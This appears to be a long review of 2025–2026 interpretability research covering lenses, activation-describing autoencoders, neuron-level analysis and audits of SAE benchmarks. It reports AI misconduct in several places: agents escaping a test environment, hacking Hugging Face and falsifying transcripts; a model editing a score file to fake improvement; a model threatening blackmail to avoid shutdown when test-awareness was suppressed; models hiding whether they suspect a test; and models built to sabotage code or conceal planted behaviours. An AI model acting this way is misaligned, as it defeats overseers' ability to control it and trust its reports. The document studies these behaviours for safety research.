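An incident at OpenAI shows how investigators can work without interpretability methods. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. In the blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) points out that their evidence consisted of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified small parts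 of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

Henry also searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of these words. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. Even with access to the model, interpretability might not have explained the incident. Henry quotes DeepMind's team as writing in 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over long periods in complex environments. This incident fits that description closely. Lindsey's reasons are therefore a strong case for better tools, but they don't show that interpretability can already explain such incidents.

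Lindsey's argument also differs from the one that led DeepMind to deprioritise SAEs. Lindsey's reasons for wanting different research are the growing need for safety work, the loss of readable reasoning and the need to investigate incidents, which would all apply even if SAEs had beaten every baseline. Anthropic's team also continues to do basic science on how models reason and how they generalise from their training.

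### The Jacobian lens

By then, the team had published two new tools for reading activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes one of them, the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later.

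Suppose an activation at a middle layer is (1, 3). At the last layer, the first number counts towards the word "spider" and the second towards "ant". An older method, the logit lens, applies the last layer's arrangement to the middle layer, so it ranks "ant" first. But if the layers in between usually swap the two numbers, the activation becomes (3, 1), and the correct reading is "spider".

The Jacobian lens estimates what the later layers usually do. The Jacobian is a table of slopes that gives the effect of a small change in each number at one layer on each number at the last layer. The researchers calculate it for many positions in 1,000 texts and take the average:

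J = average of ∂h(last layer, position t′) / ∂h(middle layer, position t), for t′ at or after t

In the example, J is the table that swaps the two numbers. To read an activation h, the researchers compute Jh, rescale it and apply the model's final step, which gives every word a score. Averaging across texts matters because a slope from a single text reflects both the model's general tendency to express a concept and how it is using the concept in that text.

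Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives evidence that these directions affect the model's answers. Claude completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. Partway through the model, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed to 6.

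They also replaced "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. Claude answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and the yuan. Each edit produced the specific answer the researchers would predict, which is much stronger evidence than a drop in performance.

The researchers then removed the most active of these directions throughout the text. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to nearly zero. The experiments on BERT had shown that a removal can cause damage by disrupting the network in general. That explanation is less likely here because other abilities survived, although those tasks may have been easier.

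Another experiment on Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests used an invented scenario in which the model, working as an email assistant, learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Without intervention, the model never threatened blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before it had written anything. When the researchers switched off the directions for these and similar words, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. This agrees with the earlier steering result, although switching off directions could have side effects.

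The lens is harder to interpret when researchers use it to infer a model's intentions. During Anthropic's checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false numbers. Anthropic presents this as a sign of the model's intent, but the word also fairly describes what the model was doing. A test on a model organism trained to sabotage code is more persuasive. The lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary coding requests where the output looked unremarkable, but showed nothing similar when applied to an unmodified model.

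The basic lens can identify only single-token concepts, and its readings from roughly the first third of the model are mostly uninterpretable. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens. Because some positions in the text give very noisy slopes, Ayonrinde and Lindsey sorted activations into groups, calculated a separate Jacobian for each group and learned how much weight to give each one. The learned weights mostly discard the groups that give poor readings. In preliminary tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the basic lens.

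### Describing activations in sentences

The other tool describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built it from two copies of the language model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy receives an activation and writes a description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The researchers train both copies together and score each description by how accurate the reconstruction is.

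A natural language autoencoder resembles an SAE with text in place of latents, and its training score is also a kind of reconstruction error. A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the two copies could develop a private code in which words have unusual meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in training directly rewards descriptions for being understandable or faithful to the model. They therefore needed other tests. Kantamneni, one of the paper's lead authors, had also led the study that compared SAE probes with baselines on 113 datasets.

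One test was a new version of the auditing game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation behind many odd habits. AI agents acted as the auditors and won if they identified this motivation. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with natural language autoencoders, and less than 3% of the time without them, even when they had other interpretability tools.

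The agents did this without access to the training data that had instilled the model's motivation. This addresses a doubt about the original game, where searching the training data had been a strong alternative to interpretability. The researchers also trained both the natural language autoencoders and the SAEs only on general text, so neither tool benefited from seeing the planted material. Still, even the better-equipped agents failed at least 85% of the time. Anthropic is also cautious about the result because the flaw was artificial.

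The tool has also given a rough measure of how often Claude recognises tests without mentioning it. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, the tool's descriptions showed signs that it suspected a test 16% of the time, although it never wrote this. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, and below 1% for real conversations whose users had agreed to share their data. If the tool had produced these signs at random, the rates should have been more alike. But test material also looks different from ordinary conversation, and the tool may be responding partly to that.

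The descriptions are known to include invented details. One quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. People can check a claim about the text by reading it, but they can't easily check a claim about the model's reasoning. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods.

The tool also takes a lot of compute, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. Anthropic therefore considers it impractical for reading every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring of a model during training. Probes take less compute and are better suited to that kind of monitoring, while the tool is more useful in investigations where nobody yet knows what to look for. In one such investigation, it helped researchers find the training data that had caused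 an early version of Opus 4.6 to answer some English questions in other languages.

### Objective tasks as a guide or as a final check

DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams now both use simple methods when these are enough and want results that help with current models. They differ more over when to introduce an objective task.

DeepMind's team recommends running a downstream test early in most projects, and within weeks even in curiosity-driven ones, to avoid again spending months improving a score that means little.

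Lindsey's team usually starts with a puzzling behaviour or an interesting question and tries many tools until it understands what is happening. Lindsey described this approach to DeepMind's team, which reported it in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey considers objective tasks useful for final validation but not particularly helpful during the research, and thinks researchers should be wary of focusing on them too much.

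The Jacobian lens is a good example of Lindsey's approach. The researchers began by asking whether a language model has internal representations that it can put into words, as people can with conscious thoughts. This question led to the lens, which was tested in experiments with swapped words and in safety audits. A team that had begun with a benchmark for detecting blackmail might well have trained a probe and stopped there. But the audit examples don't compare the lens with simpler methods, so they don't show how much it adds. The evidence for natural language autoencoders is stronger on this point because the auditing game did include such a comparison.

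DeepMind's team thought Lindsey's group had been unusually successful at exploratory research and that this justified giving the group more freedom to follow its curiosity. The team did not expect the same to apply to most of its readers.

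## The return to individual neurons in late 2026

Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, co-wrote the 2020 study of circuits in InceptionV1 and started OpenAI's 2023 project to explain GPT-2's neurons. Both made single neurons look like a poor place to start. While DeepMind's and Anthropic's teams were choosing new tools, Cammarata withdrew the case against single neurons that this work had helped make. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026 as a "working hypothesis", Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence and can study most neurons directly, without first training an SAE.

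### Rereading the image models

The most famous polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that the two share. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, explains the change. The older tools generated the image that most activated a neuron, and because the training photographs included so many cats and dogs, whiskers and fur appeared in the results. Cammarata's team constrained the generated images to activate the network the way real photographs do, and also looked at what suppressed the neuron. Fox faces and V-shaped jets of water activated it, while round shapes suppressed it. The extra examples matter because a person can find something in common between almost any two objects.

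The other famous example, which introduced the idea of superposition, was a car feature that seemed to be spread over a group of dog neurons. Cammarata says that no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination. According to Leiphone, the neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera. Cammarata never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

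InceptionV1's last layer had been the hardest to interpret, with almost no legible neurons. Cammarata kept the model's size and training data the same but made architectural changes that engineers had since adopted to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easily interpretable. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, rather than neurons that mixed unrelated things.

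In a more extreme test that Leiphone describes, Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. The ten neurons stayed interpretable, and one responded to curves at ten different angles. This is a weaker test of superposition than it seems, because the toy networks of 2022 packed in extra features only when those features were rare, and curves appear in nearly every photograph.

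*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), however, reports evidence favouring SAE latents over neurons. In its pilot study, a model rated how clearly the images generated for each of 100 random neurons and 100 random SAE latents showed one concept, and the latents scored substantially higher. But the study judged neurons by generated images, the method Cammarata blames for the original mistake.

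Instead of superposition, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows related offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". With enough imagination, anyone could invent a path between two meanings afterwards, so the better evidence is that Cammarata has watched neurons grow this way.

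### Ninety per cent of neuron poles

The essay's best-known figure concerns Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Models of this kind calculate a neuron's activation by multiplying two numbers:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), with SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the layer's input, and g and u are learned weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. If g·x is 4, the activation is about 7.9 when u·x is 2 and about −7.9 when u·x is −2. If g·x is −4, the activation is close to zero for both values of u·x.

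The neuron then adds its activation *a* times a fixed direction w to the numbers that later layers read. A positive activation adds w and a negative one subtracts it, so the two signs, called poles, can do different jobs. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These percentages count poles rather than neurons, so a neuron that responded to trains when positive and to tax law when negative would count as two poles with one job each.

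The estimates come from what Cammarata calls preliminary audits, and they depend on how many weak activations the auditor counts. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on text about the *Titanic*, 3 on other voyages and 2 on steam engines. An auditor would count one subject with a cut-off of 5 and three with a cut-off of 1. Cammarata describes a real *Titanic* neuron with weak activations on these same subjects and regards them as related. Someone with a narrower idea of "one thing" could count them separately.

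The tools also made mistakes. One looked only at the text before a word, so it recorded "unrelated jobs" for the *Titanic* neuron where the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. In samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but those samples were small and the figure covers only strong activations. It can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 2023 ratings, in which the median neuron scored 0, because those ratings also counted weaker activations, concerned a much smaller model and relied on older tools. Cammarata doesn't think much depends on the exact number, and kept one in the essay because early reviewers wanted a rough figure.

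### Goodfire's tests of sparsity and prediction

Goodfire published more systematic evidence on 10 November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's contribution therefore seems to come from its strongest activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

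They then traced which parts of the network drove each neuron and which parts used its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Some neurons were genuinely polysemantic.

This part of the paper includes random directions as baselines. They are a useful check because a clustering method may find a few tidy groups in almost anything. If random directions produced equally tidy groups, neurons would have no special status. But random directions are a weak baseline, and doing better than them wouldn't show that neurons are better units than SAE latents.

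AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model given only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly lenient. If a neuron fires only on passages about the *Titanic*, the description "ships" would be wrong, but it would still separate those passages from most random text.

A harder test replaced a neuron's real activations with ones simulated from its description. In the range where the neuron was strongly active, this undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching it off. Descriptions also helped produce text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection. Together these results are good evidence that the descriptions capture something real about strong activations.

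### How many neurons a prediction needs

All the paper's sparsity figures came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose:

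| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's figure also depends on which neurons are counted. Its test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but left intact a shared expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai calculated that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons when the shared expert was included. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered the share to 12%. According to the post, a separate test of Cammarata's 90% estimate will follow.

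Even if every neuron had a perfect description, nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token. A narrow behaviour may need far fewer. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched verbs to their subjects. They also found that neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from SAE latents, without the need to train an SAE. Arora and Wu had earlier led *AxBench*, the comparison in which SAEs did badly at steering.

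*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which six neurons, plus four that are always on, largely preserved a model's predictions after the researchers removed all the other neurons in the same six layers. However, the method left many prompts unexplained, perhaps because some computations involve many neurons.

### What a neuron adds to the output

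On 23 November, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its Fellows Program, published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). They studied both the text that activates a neuron and the direction the neuron adds to the model's running total, which they read with the Jacobian lens.

One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was active both on a question about password-cracking software and on one about the author of a Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, but the neuron's effect on the output is to promote the word "John", which fits both questions because the software is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

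Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that 99% of neurons have only one function, because a neuron can pass this test and still look polysemantic from its inputs, as the "John" neuron does. The lens also covers only single-token concepts, so it may miss some of what a neuron contributes.

Shone and Dunlap also addressed two other objections to neurons. Researchers had worried that the same concept might look different at each layer, but a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, since making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But those neurons generally represented related concepts, so a person could still follow how the model recalled the fact.

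### Neurons against trained methods

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a companion post, contains the first substantial downstream test of this new work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons by what activated them and what they added to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

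So neurons, like SAEs, usually perform worse than a trained classifier when labels are available. But neurons need neither labels nor extra training, which could help when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has collected examples. A fair comparison in that situation would be with a language model that reads the text, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in Google's tests of its monitors.

Steering with individual neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, which is a better result than SAEs got in *AxBench*. But *AxBench* also found that prompting beat every trained steering method, so matching trained methods doesn't show that neurons can compete with prompting.

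The results on auditing are closer to what safety researchers need. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had planted. The method requires access to both versions, which a developer would have but an outsider often would not. They also examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they examined appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped to show how. A benchmark that only scores a model's answers could easily miss this difference.

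### The objections to Cammarata's conclusion

The essay drew excited reactions within a day, weeks before these tests appeared. MIT Technology Review then reported on the response, and the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) gives the main criticisms. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) presented Nanda as disputing the essay, which is a sharper disagreement than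 that remark suggests.

Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right because they measure different things. In the film-review network, each of the two neurons can be described simply as a weighted count of words, but the network's classification of a review's tone depends on the difference between the two counts. Someone could describe both neurons correctly and still not know what the network does. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and says some readers have taken the claims too far.

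Another objection concerns the choice of text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would still work on jailbreaks, nonsense or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post also proposes, as a simple baseline, that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. The 95% accuracy figure doesn't show whether the descriptions do this, because it concerns when a neuron fires, not what the model does next.

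Clean neurons also wouldn't make SAEs unnecessary everywhere. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, because the need to save space is much greater there. Linsefors doesn't expect it in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Anthropic trained its SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet on the residual stream, so those SAEs may still have had superposed features to separate, even if Cammarata is right about neurons.

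### OpenAI's interest in Goodfire

OpenAI became interested in Goodfire before Cammarata published the essay. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times during the summer, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about an acquisition or partnership. The breaches gave OpenAI a practical reason to look for new tools before anyone had published a comparison of Goodfire's neuron methods with simpler ones.

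On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The others were Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, where Arora and colleagues had done their work on neurons. Goodfire is an awkward choice of independent assessor because OpenAI has considered buying it. The programme's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

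## Tests of the benchmarks themselves, 2025–2026

The arguments over SAEs and neurons relied heavily on benchmark scores. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested these scores and found serious faults in some. Most were in internal metrics, which researchers use to compare one SAE with another. Comparisons between SAEs and simpler methods on downstream tasks have different weaknesses.

### Eight scores for an SAE

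Until 2025, most engineers ranked SAEs by reconstruction and sparsity. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) gave an extreme example of how this can mislead. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could have a separate latent for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent on at a time, but nobody would learn anything from it.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore gathered eight scores and applied them to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. They kept reconstruction and added automated interpretability, in which a language model describes a latent and then uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The other six are:

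- Sparse probing selects the latents that differ most between texts with and without a concept, and measures how well a probe detects the concept from those latents alone. The main version uses a single latent.
- Feature absorption looks for unexplained gaps. A latent for words that start with S may stay off for a few of them because more specific latents have taken over.
- RAVEL changes one fact and checks that related facts survive. After an edit, a model might place Paris in Japan but still answer that people there speak French.
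- Unlearning repeats Farrell and colleagues' attempt to remove hazardous biology knowledge.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) makes a score out of SHIFT, the method that removed gender from a biography classifier. Suppose a biased classifier gets 60% on balanced data and an unbiased one gets 90%. If switching off the gender latents raises the biased classifier to 75%, it has closed half the gap and the score is 0.5.
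- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents that matter most to one probe and checks whether other probes are spared. If the intended probe loses 10 points of accuracy and the others lose 2, the score is 0.08.

The Matryoshka SAE trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. It reconstructed activations slightly worse than its rivals but came first on five of the eight scores.

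Some of these tasks, especially unlearning, resemble practical uses, but a high score means only that one SAE did better than other SAEs. SAEBench can therefore help someone choose an SAE, but not decide whether to use one. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of the tasks. They kept these tasks to cover more aspects of quality.

### Scores that fall as the SAE improves

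In May 2026 David Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, published an audit of the benchmark, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* The audit covered five of SAEBench's eight scores and a newer version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues' study.

Chanin first computed each score five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The 113-dataset score varied so little that a difference of 0.01 between two SAEs would be meaningful. TPP was much noisier. With 50 latents switched off, its average score was 0.094, and two SAEs would have to differ by 0.083 for a single run of each to distinguish them.

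The next test followed four SAEs through training. A good score should rise as an SAE learns, but TPP fell over training for all four when 50 or more latents were switched off. SCR fell for two of the four even at its standard setting of ten latents.

A score can also be steady and rising but still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features and constructed a perfect SAE by hand for comparison. At its standard setting, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the trained ones. With 500 latents switched off, the trained SAEs' SCR scores had a correlation of −0.64 with how closely their directions matched the true ones. TPP scores at the standard setting had almost no correlation with this match.

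Sparse probing did better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 for features the SAEs had enough capacity to learn. However, its scores saturated too early. Almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99 at detecting single features, although the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Researchers usually compare SAEs that differ in one small setting. Chanin trained four such variants three times each and calculated how much of the variation in each score came from the variant and how much from the random seed and the time of measurement. Only seven of the 34 versions of the scores separated the variants clearly better than chance. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error, two were versions of the 113-dataset score, and one was a part of RAVEL. Another twelve versions gave weak evidence of a difference.

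Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP at all, and found the 113-dataset score the most reliable for ranking SAEs. That score comes from a study in which adding SAE probes to ordinary ones brought no average benefit. It is probably more reliable because it uses many more datasets than the five in ordinary sparse probing, and because each probe is tuned more carefully.

The audit is limited because Chanin trained the language-model SAEs on a single small model, Gemma 2 2B, and the artificial data may differ from real activations in important ways. On altered versions of those data, SCR's correlation with the SAEs' true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

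### Partly random SAEs

Researchers had tested saliency maps by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues applied a similar idea to the SAE's own weights in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), after an experiment on artificial data.

Each artificial activation had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 features drawn from a list of 3,200. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real text. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, and all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three designs found only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, which OpenAI had used on GPT-4, found 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9%, while another design found three of the 3,200.

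So good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features. The result is less informative about how many features SAEs miss in real models, because features in the artificial data may have interfered with each other more than they do in a language model. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in a space of 100 dimensions, but only about 0.02 in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions.

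For the experiment on real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder's directions fixed at random values, or nearly so. These are the results for one design on Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Variation explained | Probing with one latent | Editing facts (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random starting values | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
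| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's headline comparison sets the fully trained SAE against the best baseline for each score. The best baselines scored 0.69 against the trained SAE's 0.72 for probing, 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability. No single baseline did that well on all three. The SAE with random directions had the best baseline score for probing but was much worse at editing. With a random encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Across designs, layers and two models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, even with only three training runs of each.

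The strongest baseline is also less random than it sounds. Each of its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction *r*. Suppose *f* is a true feature at right angles to *r*, and both have length 1. The SAE can then learn the direction

v = 0.8*r* + 0.6*f*

This direction has a similarity of 0.8 with *r*, as required, and 0.6 with the true feature *f*. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.02 with *f*, so training can still add much information. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity with *f* to about 0.31. The editing score then fell to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637, still troublingly close to the trained SAE's scores.

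### Poor SAEs or poor scores

These results could mean that trained SAEs learn little that a partly random SAE lacks, or that the scores don't measure what trained SAEs have learned. Korznikov and colleagues favour the second reading and call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

Chanin's audit helps explain the near-ties. In one check, Chanin shuffled a trained SAE's directions so that each latent had another latent's direction. Scores for sparse probing and automated interpretability stayed the same, because they depend only on when latents are active. The score on RAVEL, which uses the directions to edit the model, fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Random directions should therefore lower a probing score only slightly if the encoder can still learn.

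When Chanin randomised the whole SAE, every score fell. The 113-dataset score fell from 0.881 to 0.745 and the automated interpretability score from 0.790 to 0.694. Researchers can therefore use the scores to distinguish a trained SAE from a completely random one, although someone who saw only the 0.745 might take it for a weak but genuine result. For real activations, the evidence favours the second reading. The artificial data still give reason to worry about rare features, as does the absence of latents for many London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet's SAE.

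Neither reading changes the result of DeepMind's experiment on harmful requests, because that experiment didn't depend on any SAEBench score. But better SAEs may have been possible. Engineers relying on the faulty scores may have spent years on changes that only seemed to help, and missed changes that would have made SAEs better.

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the partly random versions alongside any new SAE design, repeating the runs, and reporting the gap between them on each score separately. This would show whether the new design has learned something the score can detect, but to be useful, an SAE would still have to beat methods other than SAEs.

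### Whether understandable latents steer better

Many researchers hoped that more interpretable latents would also be more useful. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for steering. The team trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE with SAEBench's automated interpretability test and the steering test from *AxBench*.

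The rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If there were no ties, this would mean the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, with no clear correlation among those with many active latents.

Since many latents steer badly, Wang and colleagues then selected latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next word when amplified. This improved steering scores by about 52% on average compared with the best earlier selection method. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering score was close to zero.

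Part of the explanation may be that interpretability scores depend on when a latent is on, while steering depends on its direction. The study is good evidence that an interpretability score is a weak guide to steering, but it doesn't test other uses. An auditor who wants to know what a model is doing may need understandable latents even if they are poor for steering. The study also compares SAEs only with each other, so it doesn't change the finding that prompting steers models better than SAEs do.

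### Unstable scores for written explanations

Interpretability scores also depend on choices unrelated to the SAE. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied four such choices: the text dataset, the random sample of examples, the model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of each description. They tested four common scores on SAEs from two language models. For every score, these choices together accounted for more of the variation than the SAE's design did. In one case, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%.

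Some of the variation between text collections may reflect real differences in how latents behave, since a latent for computer code will behave differently on Wikipedia. But scores also differed between two collections of general web text, and between random draws from the same collection. For three of the four scores, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance.

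This seems to conflict with Chanin's repeated runs, in which automated interpretability scores varied by only about 0.5%. But Chanin averaged across 1,000 latents, so errors for individual latents could cancel out. An average may be steady enough to compare two SAEs under identical conditions, while the score of any one latent is unreliable. That unreliability matters to anyone who picks a few highly rated latents to study or steer with. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest checking a small sample under several conditions before interpreting a difference, and publishing all the choices behind a score.

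Flawed test questions can also inflate what counts as a good score. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined a test used on Neuronpedia, a public website with descriptions of SAE latents. A language model reads a description and a short text with some tokens marked, then answers whether the marked tokens fit the description. The website had trimmed most of the positive examples to 17 tokens, with the latent's strongest activation on the ninth.

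Chen tried a rule that ignores the description and answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked. On 500 random latents from GPT-2, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models had averaged 0.838. The website hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. A second rule, which only counts the marks and depends less on that reconstruction, reached 0.969.

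OpenAI's 2023 test of GPT-4's neuron descriptions had a similar weakness. In its files, the texts that activate a neuron most strongly come first. For 400 neurons, a rule that predicts activity on the first five texts scored 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. However, Chen devised this rule after looking at the data.

The language models may not have used the shortcut, since they rarely followed the position of the marks in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. Chen also found no clear evidence that the shortcut changes which latents rank highest, and SAEBench's version of the test shows no marks. To fix the test, Chen cut texts at random positions. One model then scored 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between latents, so it must have been using their content. Chen proposes that researchers always report, as a baseline, the best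 score possible without reading the description.

### AuditBench

A stricter test of a tool is whether it helps someone find out what is wrong with a model. In the 2025 auditing game, Anthropic's teams had only one flawed model to investigate. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 flawed models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

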